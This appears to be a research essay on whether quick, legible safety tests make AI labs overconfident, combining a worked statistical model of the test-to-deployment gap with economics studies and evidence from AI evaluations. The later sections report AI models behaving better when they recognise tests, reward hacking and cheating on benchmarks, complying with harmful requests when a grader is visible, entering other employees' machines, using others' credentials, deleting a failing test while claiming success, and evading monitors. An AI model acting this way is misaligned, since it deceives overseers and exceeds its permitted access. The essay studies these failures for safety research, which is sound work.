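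Their model is useful here because it includes both the people who produce the work and those who judge it. Alignment researchers who care about their reputations could drift towards work with a clear score, while busy colleagues increasingly accept the score as sufficient. But incentives can skew effort without anyone holding a false belief. A teacher can drill students for a test while knowing exactly what the students are missing, and the employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model foresees the problem and changes the contract. Skewed effort leads to a wrong verdict only if somebody misjudges what the measured results show.

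### A calculation with the proxy gap

An invented example shows how that misjudgement could happen. A team wants to know how well a model will behave in use, on a scale where 80 is good enough and there is no maximum. It can't measure this directly, so it runs a test. The model has some true level on the test, which is the average it would get over unlimited repetitions, and

goal = proxy + gap.

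Here the proxy is the model's true level on the test, and the gap is everything about behaviour in use that the test misses. Before any testing, the team's uncertainty about the proxy has a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10). Each test result has random error with the same variance. The gap has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 15, so the test is equally likely to make the model look better or worse than it is. The proxy, the random error and the gap are independent and normally distributed.

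After *n* tests, the variance of the team's estimate of the proxy is 100/(*n* + 1). With 100 tests it is 0.99, so the standard deviation has fallen from 10 to about 1. The uncertainty about the goal also includes the variance of the gap, which is 15², or 225, so its standard deviation falls only from √325, or about 18, to √225.99, or about 15. The team has removed 90% of its uncertainty about the proxy but only 17% of its uncertainty about the goal.

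Suppose the estimate after 100 tests is 95. If the team ignores the gap between the test and use, the bar of 80 is 15 standard deviations away, and failure looks impossible. If it includes the gap, the bar is one standard deviation away, and the probability that the model falls short is about 16%. The team has analysed the same test results correctly in both cases, but in the first it has treated a conclusion about the test as a conclusion about the model's behaviour in use.

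The table shows what happens with more tests if the estimate stays at 95.

| Number of tests | Standard deviation for the proxy | Standard deviation for the goal | Chance of falling short, ignoring the gap | Chance of falling short, including the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 16.6 | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 15.3 | about 1 in 3 million | 16.3% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 15.0 | effectively zero | 15.9% |
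| 1,000 | 0.3 | 15.0 | effectively zero | 15.9% |

**More tests of the same kind cannot bring the risk below 15.9%.** At one test an hour, the team reaches 100 tests in just over four days, but it learns almost everything this test can show about the goal from the first ten. A team that ignores the gap becomes far more confident over those four days, even though its actual risk hardly changes.

Speed matters because it lets the team run many tests. A slow test with the same gap would cause the same error after 100 runs, but those runs might take years. By then the team would probably have learned something about the gap from other sources, such as how people were using the model.

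A gap that averages zero doesn't bias the estimate, since it makes models look worse as often as better, but ignoring it makes the team too confident. Success looks too certain when the estimate is above the bar, and failure looks too certain when it is below. Labs usually keep training a model until it scores well and only then decide whether to rely on it, so most decisions to go ahead happen above the bar, where ignoring the gap makes the verdict too favourable. If training has also inflated the score, the gap will tend to be negative and the real risk will be higher still. With a mean gap of −5, for example, the risk would be about 25%.

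### Evidence that would reduce the risk

The team needs evidence about the goal or the gap. Suppose it monitors the model's behaviour in real use, perhaps for months, and gets a single estimate of the goal with the same random error as one quick test. If the result is also 95, the probability of falling short drops from 16% to just under 4%. If the result is 75, the team should lower its estimate of the goal to about 81, and the probability rises to about 45%. The team learns more from that one observation than from another 900 quick tests, whatever the result.

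A second kind of test can also help. If its gap is the same size as the first test's but unrelated to it, and both tests give the same answer, the risk falls to about 8%. But two tests often share a weakness. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well on both, so the second test adds much less evidence than it seems to.

Researchers can sometimes study the gap between test results and behaviour after release directly, as they did when they suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness. A lab could also compare earlier models' test scores with how those models behaved after release to learn how large the gap usually is. Both methods take more work than rerunning the benchmark, and the second requires waiting for evidence from after release.

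### When there is no error

Ignoring the gap does little harm if the gap is small. If its standard deviation were 5 instead of 15, the chance of falling short after 100 tests would be about 1 in 600, and a lab that requires 95% confidence would be right to go ahead on an estimate of 95. In this example, the same is true for any standard deviation up to about 9. A team that knew its gap was this small could sensibly rely on quick tests alone.

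A large gap need not cause an error either, if the decision-makers allow for it. From the same 100 results, they would estimate an 84% probability of acceptable behaviour and compare that with the probability they require. A lab that requires 95% would hold back, while one that requires 80% would go ahead, as it would have if it had ignored the gap. For the second lab, allowing for the gap would matter only if it later raised its standard or used the same test for a more dangerous model.

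The arithmetic can't show whether real researchers ignore the gap. They might, because the tests give a precise figure for uncertainty about the proxy but not for the gap. Researchers have to estimate the gap's size by judgement, and colleagues can dispute that estimate in a way that they can't dispute the score. But researchers also know that benchmarks are imperfect, and many say so in their papers. To find out whether they allow for this enough, we would have to compare their confidence with how often they turn out to be right.

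## Has the effect been observed in experiments and in other sciences?

Economists have looked for the streetlight effect in a laboratory game and in forty years of research on the genetics of disease. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) found that people who can see one attractive option tend to settle for it and search less for something better. In their model, this happens even though everyone reasons correctly from accurate data. The study is therefore better evidence about what people choose to work on than about how much they trust that work.

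### A known option that is good enough

In the model, a group of people choose among several projects, once in each of two periods. Each project has a low, medium or high value. Everyone knows how common each value is, but not which projects have it. People choose in turn and can see which projects others have picked. At the end of the first period, everyone learns the value of each project that somebody chose, and then they all choose again. Each person earns the sum of the values of their two choices. Any number of people can share a project without reducing what each earns, so one person's discovery can benefit the whole group in the second period.

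Suppose there are five people and five projects. Each project has a 60% chance of being worth 0, a 20% chance of being worth 50 and a 20% chance of being worth 100, so an unknown project is worth 30 on average. With no other information, each person tries a different project in the first period, because they lose nothing by spreading out and learn the most that way. They earn 30 each on average. There is about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) that at least one project is worth 100, and a 25% chance that the best is worth 50. In the second period everyone moves to the best project and earns about 80 each on average, for a total of about 110 each over the two periods.

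Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one particular project is worth 50. A person who tries an unknown project instead earns 20 less on average in the first period, but has a 20% chance of finding a project worth 100, which would add 50 in the second period. The average gain of 10 is smaller than the loss of 20, so all five people take the known project twice. They earn 100 each, about 10 less than they could have expected without the information, and they never find a project worth 100.

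In general, the known project is good enough to stop people exploring if

*M* − (*p*L × *L* + *p*M × *M* + *p*H × *H*) > *p*H × (*H* − *M*),

where *L*, *M* and *H* are the low, medium and high values and each *p* is the probability of that value. The left side is what an explorer gives up in the first period, and the right side is what the explorer can expect to gain in the second. In the example, the condition holds for any medium value above 40.

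Nobody in this example makes a mistake. An explorer gives up 20 and raises the group's expected earnings in the second period by 50, but that is only 10 for each person, including the explorer. Everyone would therefore rather someone else explored, which economists call free-riding. If the group could agree that four people would try the unknown projects while the fifth took the known one, average earnings would be about 114, and the same information would leave the group better off than having none.

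The loss also depends on the medium value and on how common top projects are. In the example, nobody explores if the medium value is above 40, and the information lowers average earnings as long as that value is below about 56. Slightly below 40, too few people explore. At 39, only one person does, and average earnings are about 88, against about 105 without the information. Above about 56, the known project pays so well that the group earns more by settling for it, though it never finds the best one. Hoelzemann and colleagues point out that the loss also disappears if top projects are very rare, because exploring is then not worthwhile even for the group, or very common, because people then explore for their own benefit.

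### The gem experiment

To see whether people behave like this, the researchers ran the game online in December 2024, mostly with students. In the version that matches the model, 120 people played 20 rounds each in anonymous groups of five. Each of five mountains hid a topaz, a ruby or a diamond, with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, as in the example. In a typical round, the gems were worth 1, 6 and 11. Some rounds began with every gem hidden, and others with one gem visible. Each player's pay depended partly on their earnings in one randomly chosen round.

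The table gives the averages. The last column covers only rounds in which at least one mountain held a diamond.

| What players saw at the start | Group earnings, as a share of the maximum | Hidden mountains explored | Rounds in which the group found a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 83% | 100% |
| A topaz | 75% | 89% | 100% |
| A ruby | 68% | 45% | 46% |
| A diamond | 99% | 3% | 100% |

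After adjusting for differences in sessions, gem values and order of play, Hoelzemann and colleagues estimate that showing a ruby cut group earnings by about 5% and the chance of finding a diamond by 56%. Showing a topaz had no clear effect on either, so information reduced exploration only when it revealed a gem worth having.

In the first period, groups that saw a ruby earned 4.8 more, in the game's currency, than groups with no information. In the second period, they earned 8.0 less. Anyone who compared the two conditions halfway through would have concluded that the ruby helped the group.

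People explored more than the model predicts. For every set of gem values in the experiment, the condition above implies that nobody should explore after seeing a ruby, yet groups still tried 45% of the hidden mountains. Attitudes to risk explain part of this. The most risk-averse quarter of players were 13 percentage points less likely than the others to pass up the ruby in the first period, while the least risk-averse quarter were 17 points more likely. The known option still attracted players strongly, but less so when they had to compete for the same gems.

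### The search for disease genes

Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in medical research. Two rare diseases illustrate the pattern they expected. In 1982 a study moderately linked Tangier disease, which causes extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol, to a gene called APOA1. Researchers concentrated on that gene and did not find the real cause, mutations in a gene called ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, found only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991, although a similar number of papers had been published on each disease.

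For a systematic test, the researchers used a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They counted the top 10% of these links as high-value, the next 30% as medium and the rest as low. For each disease, they recorded the best gene that scientists had found by 2000, then checked whether scientists had found a high-value gene by 2019. They compared diseases whose best early gene was medium-value with those whose best was low-value, adjusting for the type of disease and the number of publications.

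The diseases with the more promising start did worse. The paper's headline figures are 16 percentage points fewer breakthroughs and an average delay of 2.8 years, and the sample given in its introduction is 3,864 diseases. Its main table shows smaller effects, 10.5 percentage points and 1.7 years, across 4,760 diseases. These smaller figures are the better guide to diseases in general, because the headline figures closely match a separate check that covers only diseases with more than 25 publications. A medium-value start also reduced the number of new genes scientists studied per paper by about a fifth.

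These diseases might simply have no high-value gene, in which case scientists would find a few medium ones and then nothing better, however widely they searched. To rule this out, the researchers needed what economists call an instrumental variable: something that affected which genes scientists found early but had no other effect on later breakthroughs.

A human gene is cheaper to study if laboratory mice have a version of it, and such genes appear in publications about 2.6 years earlier than others. The share of these genes that turn out to be of medium value varies by disease. It is 7 of 27 for Tangier disease and 2 of 23 for Gardner syndrome. The higher this share, the more likely that the best early find was a medium-value gene that scientists had studied because it was cheaper to study.

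Hoelzemann and colleagues use this variation to estimate that a medium-value start reduces the chance of a breakthrough by 60 percentage points and delays it by 15.9 years. These figures are inflated because the comparison group here includes diseases for which scientists had already found a high-value gene by 2000. Those diseases make up 58% of the full sample and count as breakthroughs by definition. The share of medium-value genes may also affect breakthroughs directly, because a disease whose convenient genes are mostly medium-value could have fewer high-value genes to find.

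The paper's other checks gave more mixed results than its summary suggests. Among diseases for which scientists eventually found a high-value gene, starting with a medium-value one was associated with a delay of only 0.7 years, which could be due to chance. If only the top 5% of links count as high-value, or if the early period ends in 1995 instead of 2000, the effect on breakthroughs falls to about 2 percentage points, which is also consistent with chance. The gene scores date from 2020, and with scores from 2015 the effect is 4.9 points.

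The effect on exploration holds up much better. It persists with each of those changes in definition. Tracking each disease from year to year, the researchers also found that the number of new genes per paper dropped by about 24% of its average after the first medium-value discovery, with no sign of a decline beforehand. **A promising early result does seem to narrow the search, but it is less certain how often the narrower search misses a breakthrough.**

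### Trials that finish sooner

In the gem game, players wait the same amount of time to learn about any mountain, so the mountains differ in what players already know about them. Medical trials provide evidence about the effect of waiting, because some treatments take much longer to test than others.

Budish, Roin and Williams, in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research* (2015), found less investment in cancer drugs for groups of patients who take longer to study. To show that a drug extends life, a trial has to follow patients until enough of them have died for a difference to appear. That happens relatively soon with late-stage cancer, but can take many years with early-stage cancer or with a drug meant to prevent the disease. Budish and colleagues concluded from several kinds of evidence that private research is distorted away from long-term projects.

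A drug company may avoid slow trials for two reasons. It may care too much about the near future, which economists call short-termism. A slow trial also reduces sales, because patents run for a fixed time. If a patent has 18 years left when a trial begins, a three-year trial leaves 15 years to sell the drug without competition, while a 12-year trial leaves six. The company would then prefer the drug with the shorter trial even if it were perfectly patient and judged both drugs correctly.

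This is the closest parallel to the claim that people favour work with fast results, and it concerns real investment rather than a game. But firms have a commercial reason to avoid delay, because their patents run out. We therefore can't infer from their trials that fast feedback would have the same effect on researchers with nothing to sell. The trials are also evidence of where firms put their money, which doesn't establish whether anyone is too confident in late-stage drugs.

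Budish and colleagues analyse surrogate endpoints as one remedy. These are early signs that a treatment works, such as a shrinking tumour, which a trial can measure instead of waiting to see how long patients live. They shorten trials, so they should draw investment towards the slow projects that firms neglect. But they help patients only if the early sign predicts survival. If a drug shrinks tumours without extending lives, a quick trial will make it look like a success. A fast proxy measure could therefore reduce the bias in which projects people choose while biasing their judgement of which treatments work.

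Researchers face a similar trade-off when they plant a fault in a model to test work on scheming. The planted fault serves as the surrogate endpoint.

### How experts score novel work

The evidence so far is about what people do, and only indirectly about what they believe. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, come closer to measuring judgement. They worked with a leading US medical school to run a real competition for research proposals on diseases of the endocrine system, which produces hormones. The competition drew 150 proposals, and the researchers randomly assigned 15 to each of 142 senior and junior faculty members, who scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10. Evaluators and applicants didn't know each other's identities.

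A librarian gave each proposal a set of standard keywords, and the researchers measured its novelty as the share of possible keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 21 million medical papers. They estimate that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel because of its novelty, a difference of about one standard deviation. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals, while a little extra novelty raised the scores of more conventional ones.

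The size of this penalty depends heavily on statistical adjustments. The main estimate uses only 689 of the 2,130 scores, because the researchers had the necessary details only for authors from the school's own university. It adjusts for the author's record, the topic and features of the text, such as length and number of figures. Without these adjustments, the penalty is only 0.25 points, which could be due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues argue that further adjustments tend to make the penalty larger, so a factor they missed is unlikely to explain it. But they couldn't assign novelty at random, and they acknowledge that highly novel proposals may really be worth less on average.

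The researchers could measure a different effect, that of expertise, more reliably because they assigned evaluators at random. Evaluators whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose research was furthest away. The researchers found no sign that this came from self-interest, and suggest that experts notice more of a proposal's flaws.

If the same is true in AI labs, the people who know post-training best might be its harshest critics, and managers who see only the scores would be more likely to be overconfident. The analogy is loose because the evaluators were judging strangers' plans rather than their own results. But the finding counts against the idea that working closely with a method is enough to make people trust it too much.

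Citations provide more direct evidence about slow feedback. The World Economic Forum (2016) describes an analysis of 773,311 papers from 2001, which counted a paper as novel if it combined existing knowledge in an unprecedented way. The highly novel papers, about 11% of the total, often attracted few citations for a long time and then had more impact later. A university that counted citations after three years would therefore tend to underrate them, even if its count were accurate. Waiting longer reduces this bias.

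A university that knew this could make allowances, and evaluators don't always penalise novelty. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Machado of 139 Austrian grant proposals. Human evaluators were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as more novel, but the language model GPT-4o was not. The human result may differ from the medical school's because the two studies measured novelty differently. A person who calls an idea novel may mean it as praise, whereas the unusual keyword pairs used in the medical school study could just as easily come from a confused proposal.

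However, knowing about a problem doesn't always lead people to correct it. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, reviewed 60 years of behavioural research and found no improvement in statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect, despite repeated calls for larger samples. In their model, no scientist cheats, but labs that publish more have more successors, who copy their methods. In this way, a field could keep relying on weak tests long after its members learned they were weak.

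### Do these results apply to AI labs?

Post-training resembles the ruby in some respects. Its results are useful and visible, while interpretability, theory and research on scheming are riskier but might turn out to be worth more. A researcher could understand all this and still choose post-training, because whoever makes a breakthrough on the harder problems will probably publish it. If many researchers reason this way, the field will do too little of the harder work, even though each of them judges post-training correctly.

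This explanation fits independent researchers, or several labs that read each other's papers, better than it fits a single lab. The players in the gem game had no way to agree on who would explore, but the head of a lab can assign four teams to the unknown projects and keep one on post-training. The whole lab benefits from whatever those four teams find. A lab that puts everyone on post-training may be free-riding on other labs or have some other reason, but its own researchers' inability to coordinate is not a good explanation.

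Slow feedback makes the problem worse. In the model, every project shows its value after one period. Suppose instead that the game from the earlier example continues for many years, with the same payoffs each year, and an unknown project takes three years to show its value. Someone who tries it gives up 20 a year for three years, a total of 60. Afterwards the discovery is worth an average of 10 a year to that person, who therefore gains from exploring only if there are more than six further years to use the result. The discovery is worth 50 a year to the group as a whole, so the group makes up the loss in a little over one year. If the project took only one year to show its value, the explorer would need more than two further years, and the group less than half a year.

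A growing delay therefore discourages individuals from exploring long before exploring stops being worthwhile for the group. If time is short enough, even a perfectly coordinated group should choose the quick project. For example, a lab that needs a result for a model it plans to release in six months has a good reason to prefer post-training to a three-year interpretability project. Neither the individuals' reluctance to explore nor the lab's preference involves a false belief about post-training.

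None of this makes a lab too confident. A player who takes the ruby knows that it is a ruby, what it is worth, and that a diamond could be behind another mountain. The player therefore has no proxy gap to ignore, in the sense used in the earlier calculation. For a lab to misjudge adequacy in the way the claim describes, it would have to mistake the ruby for a diamond.

Narrow exploration could plausibly lead to excess confidence when people don't know the odds. With four mountains still hidden, the chance that at least one holds a diamond is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%. The players know the odds and can work this out, so a group that never explores has no reason to believe that the ruby is the best gem available. Alignment researchers don't know the odds. If few people look for failures that post-training can't fix, few will turn up, and a lab could take that as a sign that post-training is enough.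 This error of judgement could happen without a profit motive. But Hoelzemann and colleagues measured only what people chose and earned, not what they believed about the options they left unexplored.

A similar experiment could test confidence directly. Players would see a score for each option, only loosely related to its value, and estimate the probability that the option was good enough. One group would get a new score every minute, and another would get the same scores spread over several weeks. If legibility bias exists, the first group should be more confident and more often wrong, even though both groups saw the same evidence.

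## Do good scores on fast tests predict good behaviour elsewhere?

Quick tests are enough on their own only if the proxy gap is small. To measure that gap, researchers have to test the same behaviour twice, once with a quick test and once in conditions closer to real use. A few studies since 2025 have done this or something like it, and their results differ even on whether quick tests overstate or understate good behaviour.

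### A misbehaviour rate of zero

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored almost perfectly on Anthropic's simplest safety tests, in which the model gets a single request and should refuse it if it is harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), its report on testing the model, gives a harmless response rate of 99.29%, up from 98.22% for Claude Sonnet 4. The new model also refused only 0.02% of innocent requests. Anthropic describes these tests as close to saturated. A later model could still score noticeably worse on them but hardly any better, so the company put more work into ambiguous requests and longer conversations.

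Other tests put the model in an invented situation where it could do something seriously wrong. In one, a series of emails tempts it to blackmail someone. Google DeepMind's two figures for Sonnet 4.5, 0% misbehaviour as tested and roughly 8% with its evaluation awareness partly suppressed, come from this kind of test.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers had a reason to doubt the 0%. They found that reading the blackmail emails activated features inside the model that seemed to represent how artificial the situation was. They suppressed those features with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model then mentioned being tested much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more.

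DeepMind's figures suggest a gap of about eight percentage points, but the true gap could be larger or smaller. The researchers only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so a model with no suspicion might do worse. Steering can also affect a model in ways unrelated to recognising tests, which would make the estimate too high. Misbehaviour rose only in some cases, so the eight points can't be added to every score the model received. The figure also doesn't mean that the model would misbehave in 8% of ordinary conversations, since very few users create situations where it could blackmail someone.

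Even with its awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models, according to Transformer. **The tests were right that the new model was no worse than its predecessors, and wrong that it never misbehaved.**

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that studies scheming, had the same worry and could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025). For its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic chose not to publish full results from the suite that included the blackmail scenario. The suite was made up of many variants of just three stories, and the model often remarked that it was in a test. Anthropic writes, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that it does not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind. In this case,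 at least, the lab withheld a good score because it allowed for a gap between test results and real behaviour.

### Training that fixes only the behaviour under test

Good test scores can also fail to predict behaviour elsewhere because the test covers a different kind of task, even if the model does not distinguish between the test and real use. Anthropic found an example in November 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a pretrained model about ways to reward hack, through invented documents or its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on some of the tasks Anthropic uses to train its real models. The model learned to exploit the scoring of those tasks and became misaligned in ways that went well beyond cheating at them.

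The researchers next gave the model ordinary safety training using chatbot-style conversations. The model then behaved well on tests in the same style, but the misalignment remained on agentic tasks, where a model takes a series of actions with tools. A lab that had run only the chat tests would have concluded that the safety training worked.

MacDiarmid and colleagues had to tell the model about reward hacks in advance, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces this result. But the training tasks were real, so the result is a more realistic warning than one from a model with a fault that researchers built in directly.

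Anthropic returned to the subject in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes the follow-up, in which Qi and colleagues collected the worst training tasks they could find, including malformed ones that mostly reward cheating, and trained a version of Claude on them. They called this model Hacker Opus.

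Hacker Opus cheated freely on benchmarks, and hacked when the researchers simulated the conditions that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Yet it did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and refused to escape onto the internet when urged to. The researchers could get it to do both by telling it that its answer would be graded and making the grader visible in its environment.

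Hacker Opus makes it harder to blame the speed of the tests for the faults they miss. The check that revealed the fault, an alignment test with a visible grader, was as quick to run as the tests without one that missed it. The usual tests lacked variety, which a lab could add without waiting months, but it would have to know what to vary. Qi and colleagues knew which habit they had trained into the model, so they could look for situations that might bring it out. A lab testing a new model doesn't know in advance which habits to look for.

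Good results can carry over to tests that weren't used in training. The results from Chen and colleagues' automated researchers mostly did, but those tests were also quick.

### Attackers and general ability

Attack success rates in testing can also differ from those in use, because the defence faces different attacks. In October 2025, researchers reported that defences with published attack success rates near zero failed once attackers adapted to them.

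*Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, and with the computing power used to train them. Many of the safety scores rose closely with both. A developer could therefore build a more capable model, do no new safety work, and present the higher safety score as progress on safety.

A safety benchmark can correlate with general capability and still measure a model's behaviour accurately. If a more knowledgeable model makes fewer false statements, its users are better off. But if the correlation between a safety score and general capability is 0.9, capability accounts for 81% of the variation between models (0.9²), and a lab that credits its alignment team with all of an improvement will usually give it too much credit.

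By late 2026, the newest models fitted this picture less neatly. GPT-6.2 Astra is among OpenAI's most capable models. Zvi's commentary on its system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, points out that in OpenAI's own tests, the model did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment measures and worse on some. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and OpenAI had to adjust it after finding that it resisted jailbreaks less well. Capability rose but these scores did not, so they can't simply reflect capability.

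Capability can still influence safety scores in another way, because more capable models are better at noticing tests. The 2024 criticism was that a safety benchmark might actually measure general ability. If a model recognises a test, its score may also reflect how it behaves in tests rather than how it behaves elsewhere.

### Models that do worse when tested

OpenAI has published the best direct comparison so far between a quick test and real use, and its result conflicts with most of the evidence above. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how AI agents respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle in the middle of a long task. They measured how often each of six models responded properly in a test, then looked for comparable situations in production (actual use by customers or staff).

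All six models did better in production, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The production cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The six models' gaps are larger than the eight-point gap for Sonnet 4.5, and in the opposite direction.

The models often recognised the test. Their written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of production cases. If models behave better when they think they are being watched, we would expect higher scores in the test.

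Hsu and Arnesen think the explanation is what the models believed the test was for. Some guessed correctly that it was about respecting warnings. Others guessed that it was about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page. A warning in a file halfway through a task can look much like an injected instruction, so a model that suspects an injection test will think it is doing well by ignoring the warning. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts where they guessed the right purpose, 22.8% of those where they guessed prompt injection, and 46.1% overall.

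We can't tell from those figures alone whether the guess caused the behaviour, because a model that takes warnings seriously might also be more likely to guess that a test is about warnings. So the researchers varied what they told the model. Telling it that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate.

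A developer could easily misread an improvement on a test like this. If a lab noticed that its models misunderstood the test and rewrote the scenarios to make their purpose clearer, the scores would go up, perhaps by a lot, without any change in the models or in how they treat warnings in real use.

The same mechanism might explain why the Sonnet 4.5 result went the other way. When a series of emails gives a model an obvious opportunity for blackmail, the model is unlikely to misunderstand what is being tested. If it recognises the test, it knows the right answer, and its score will tend to be too good. When a test's purpose is less clear, a model that recognises the test can guess the purpose wrongly and score worse than it should. Nobody has yet tested this explanation across many kinds of evaluation. If it is right, scores would be most inflated on the most obvious tests, including many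 of those about extreme misbehaviour.

The study is limited because its test situations only approximately match the production cases and all six models come from one company. As OpenAI notes, though, models with better test scores tended to behave better in production, so the scores were still somewhat useful for comparing models, even though they did not match any model's actual rate.

### A gap that changes between models

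The models' ability to recognise tests keeps changing, so the gap between their test scores and their behaviour elsewhere may change too. If the gap were constant, a lab could measure it once, as Hsu and Arnesen did for warnings, and correct later scores.

In 2025, researchers from Apollo and MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. All the models guessed "test" too often. This could make tests more informative, because a model that suspects real work is a test has less reason to behave worse there than in a test.

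Training can make a model think more about tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) defines metagaming as reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or supervised, rather than about the task itself. OpenAI saw metagaming increase in o3 and later models during reinforcement learning aimed at capability, with no special training on tests. Alignment training can have a similar effect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that some of the alignment training Apollo tried with OpenAI at least doubled evaluation awareness.

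Hobbhahn's finding makes post-training scores harder to interpret. If a training method makes a model both better behaved and quicker to spot tests, the rise in its score reflects both effects, and the team can't tell how much of that rise will carry over to real use.

Anthropic's newest models show the trend as well. Anthropic has an investigator with interpretability tools review the transcripts of its automated audits, and a judge then scores from 1 to 10 how far awareness of being tested shaped the model's behaviour. A score of 6 or higher means that the internal evidence connected this awareness to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, Claude Opus 5.5 in 36% and Claude Opus 5 in 32%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures and mainly criticises Anthropic for saying almost nothing about whether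 the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

A rough calculation shows why the complaint is fair. Suppose a model behaves well in every transcript, and awareness of the test shaped a choice in 43% of them. The true rate of misbehaviour in these situations could be anywhere from 0%, if none of those choices would have been bad without the awareness, to 43%, if all of them would have been. Knowing how often a model recognises a test therefore does little to show how much its behaviour would differ elsewhere. To find that out, researchers need to change what the model believes and see what it does, as they did with Sonnet 4.5 and with the warnings.

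Even the measured frequency may be too low. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than its researchers believe. The company is working on more realistic tests but admits that its measures of this awareness are imperfect.

These trends make an unchanged score hard to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Zvi concludes that OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading over time. His conclusion would follow if awareness always made scores too high, but in Hsu and Arnesen's study it was associated with scores that were too low. The newer model could therefore be slightly better or slightly worse in use than the older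 one, despite their similar scores.

### Faults that appear in real use

A lab can avoid the problem of recognisable tests by monitoring what models do in real use. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that internal use of a model built for long tasks had exposed failures that tests before deployment had missed. The company then built a new monitoring system and replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the bad actions, and those it missed were minor. In one of the situations, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared, so it logged in to other running machines to look around, and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees.

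Outside OpenAI, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading a monitor. In one session, an agent could not convert a failing test to a new format, so it deleted the test and said the conversion was complete.

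Zhang measured real behaviour without a matching test, so the 2% can't be used to estimate the gap between test results and real behaviour. But these failures are common enough for quick tests to find. If a fault occurs in 2% of sessions, 150 realistic test sessions have a 95% chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.98^150). A lab that ran that many and found no cases should suspect that its sessions were unrealistic, or that its scoring relied on the agent's own account of what it had done.

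Real use is also an imperfect standard. OpenAI notes that monitors miss some misbehaviour, and that safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next. Its staff use models for research, so the faults they run into may not be typical of other work. The company therefore also gives AI auditors a large computing budget to search for failures. The auditors have found, among other things, models using other people's credentials to finish a task and inventing replacements for lost records without telling the user.

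### Better than another model, or good enough?

The table sets out the comparisons in which researchers checked a good or bad result against something else.

| Models | What the quick test showed | What the other check showed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% misbehaviour | Roughly 8% with evaluation awareness partly suppressed | About 8 points; the test was too favourable |
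| MacDiarmid and colleagues' reward hacker, after safety training | Good behaviour in chat-style tests | Continued misalignment on agentic tasks | Success on one kind of task, failure on the other |
| Hacker Opus, as Astral Codex Ten describes it | No worse than ordinary Opus | Harmful compliance when a grader was visible | No sign of the fault until the situation changed |
| Six OpenAI models, in Hsu and Arnesen's study | 46.1% success with warnings overall | Higher success for every model in production | 10.2 to 37.4 points; the test was too harsh |

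There are too few cases, and they differ too much, for an average gap to be meaningful. Researchers also deliberately trained the models in the second and third rows in a way likely to cause trouble. But the spread is wide enough to show that gaps aren't always just a few points. The hypothetical gap in the earlier calculation, with a standard deviation of 15 points, doesn't look unreasonably large compared with Hsu and Arnesen's results.

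A test can have a large gap and still rank models correctly. Write *T* for a model's true level on the test and *G* for its gap, so that its behaviour in use is *T* + *G*. Model A is really better than model B if

*T*A − *T*B > *G*B − *G*A.

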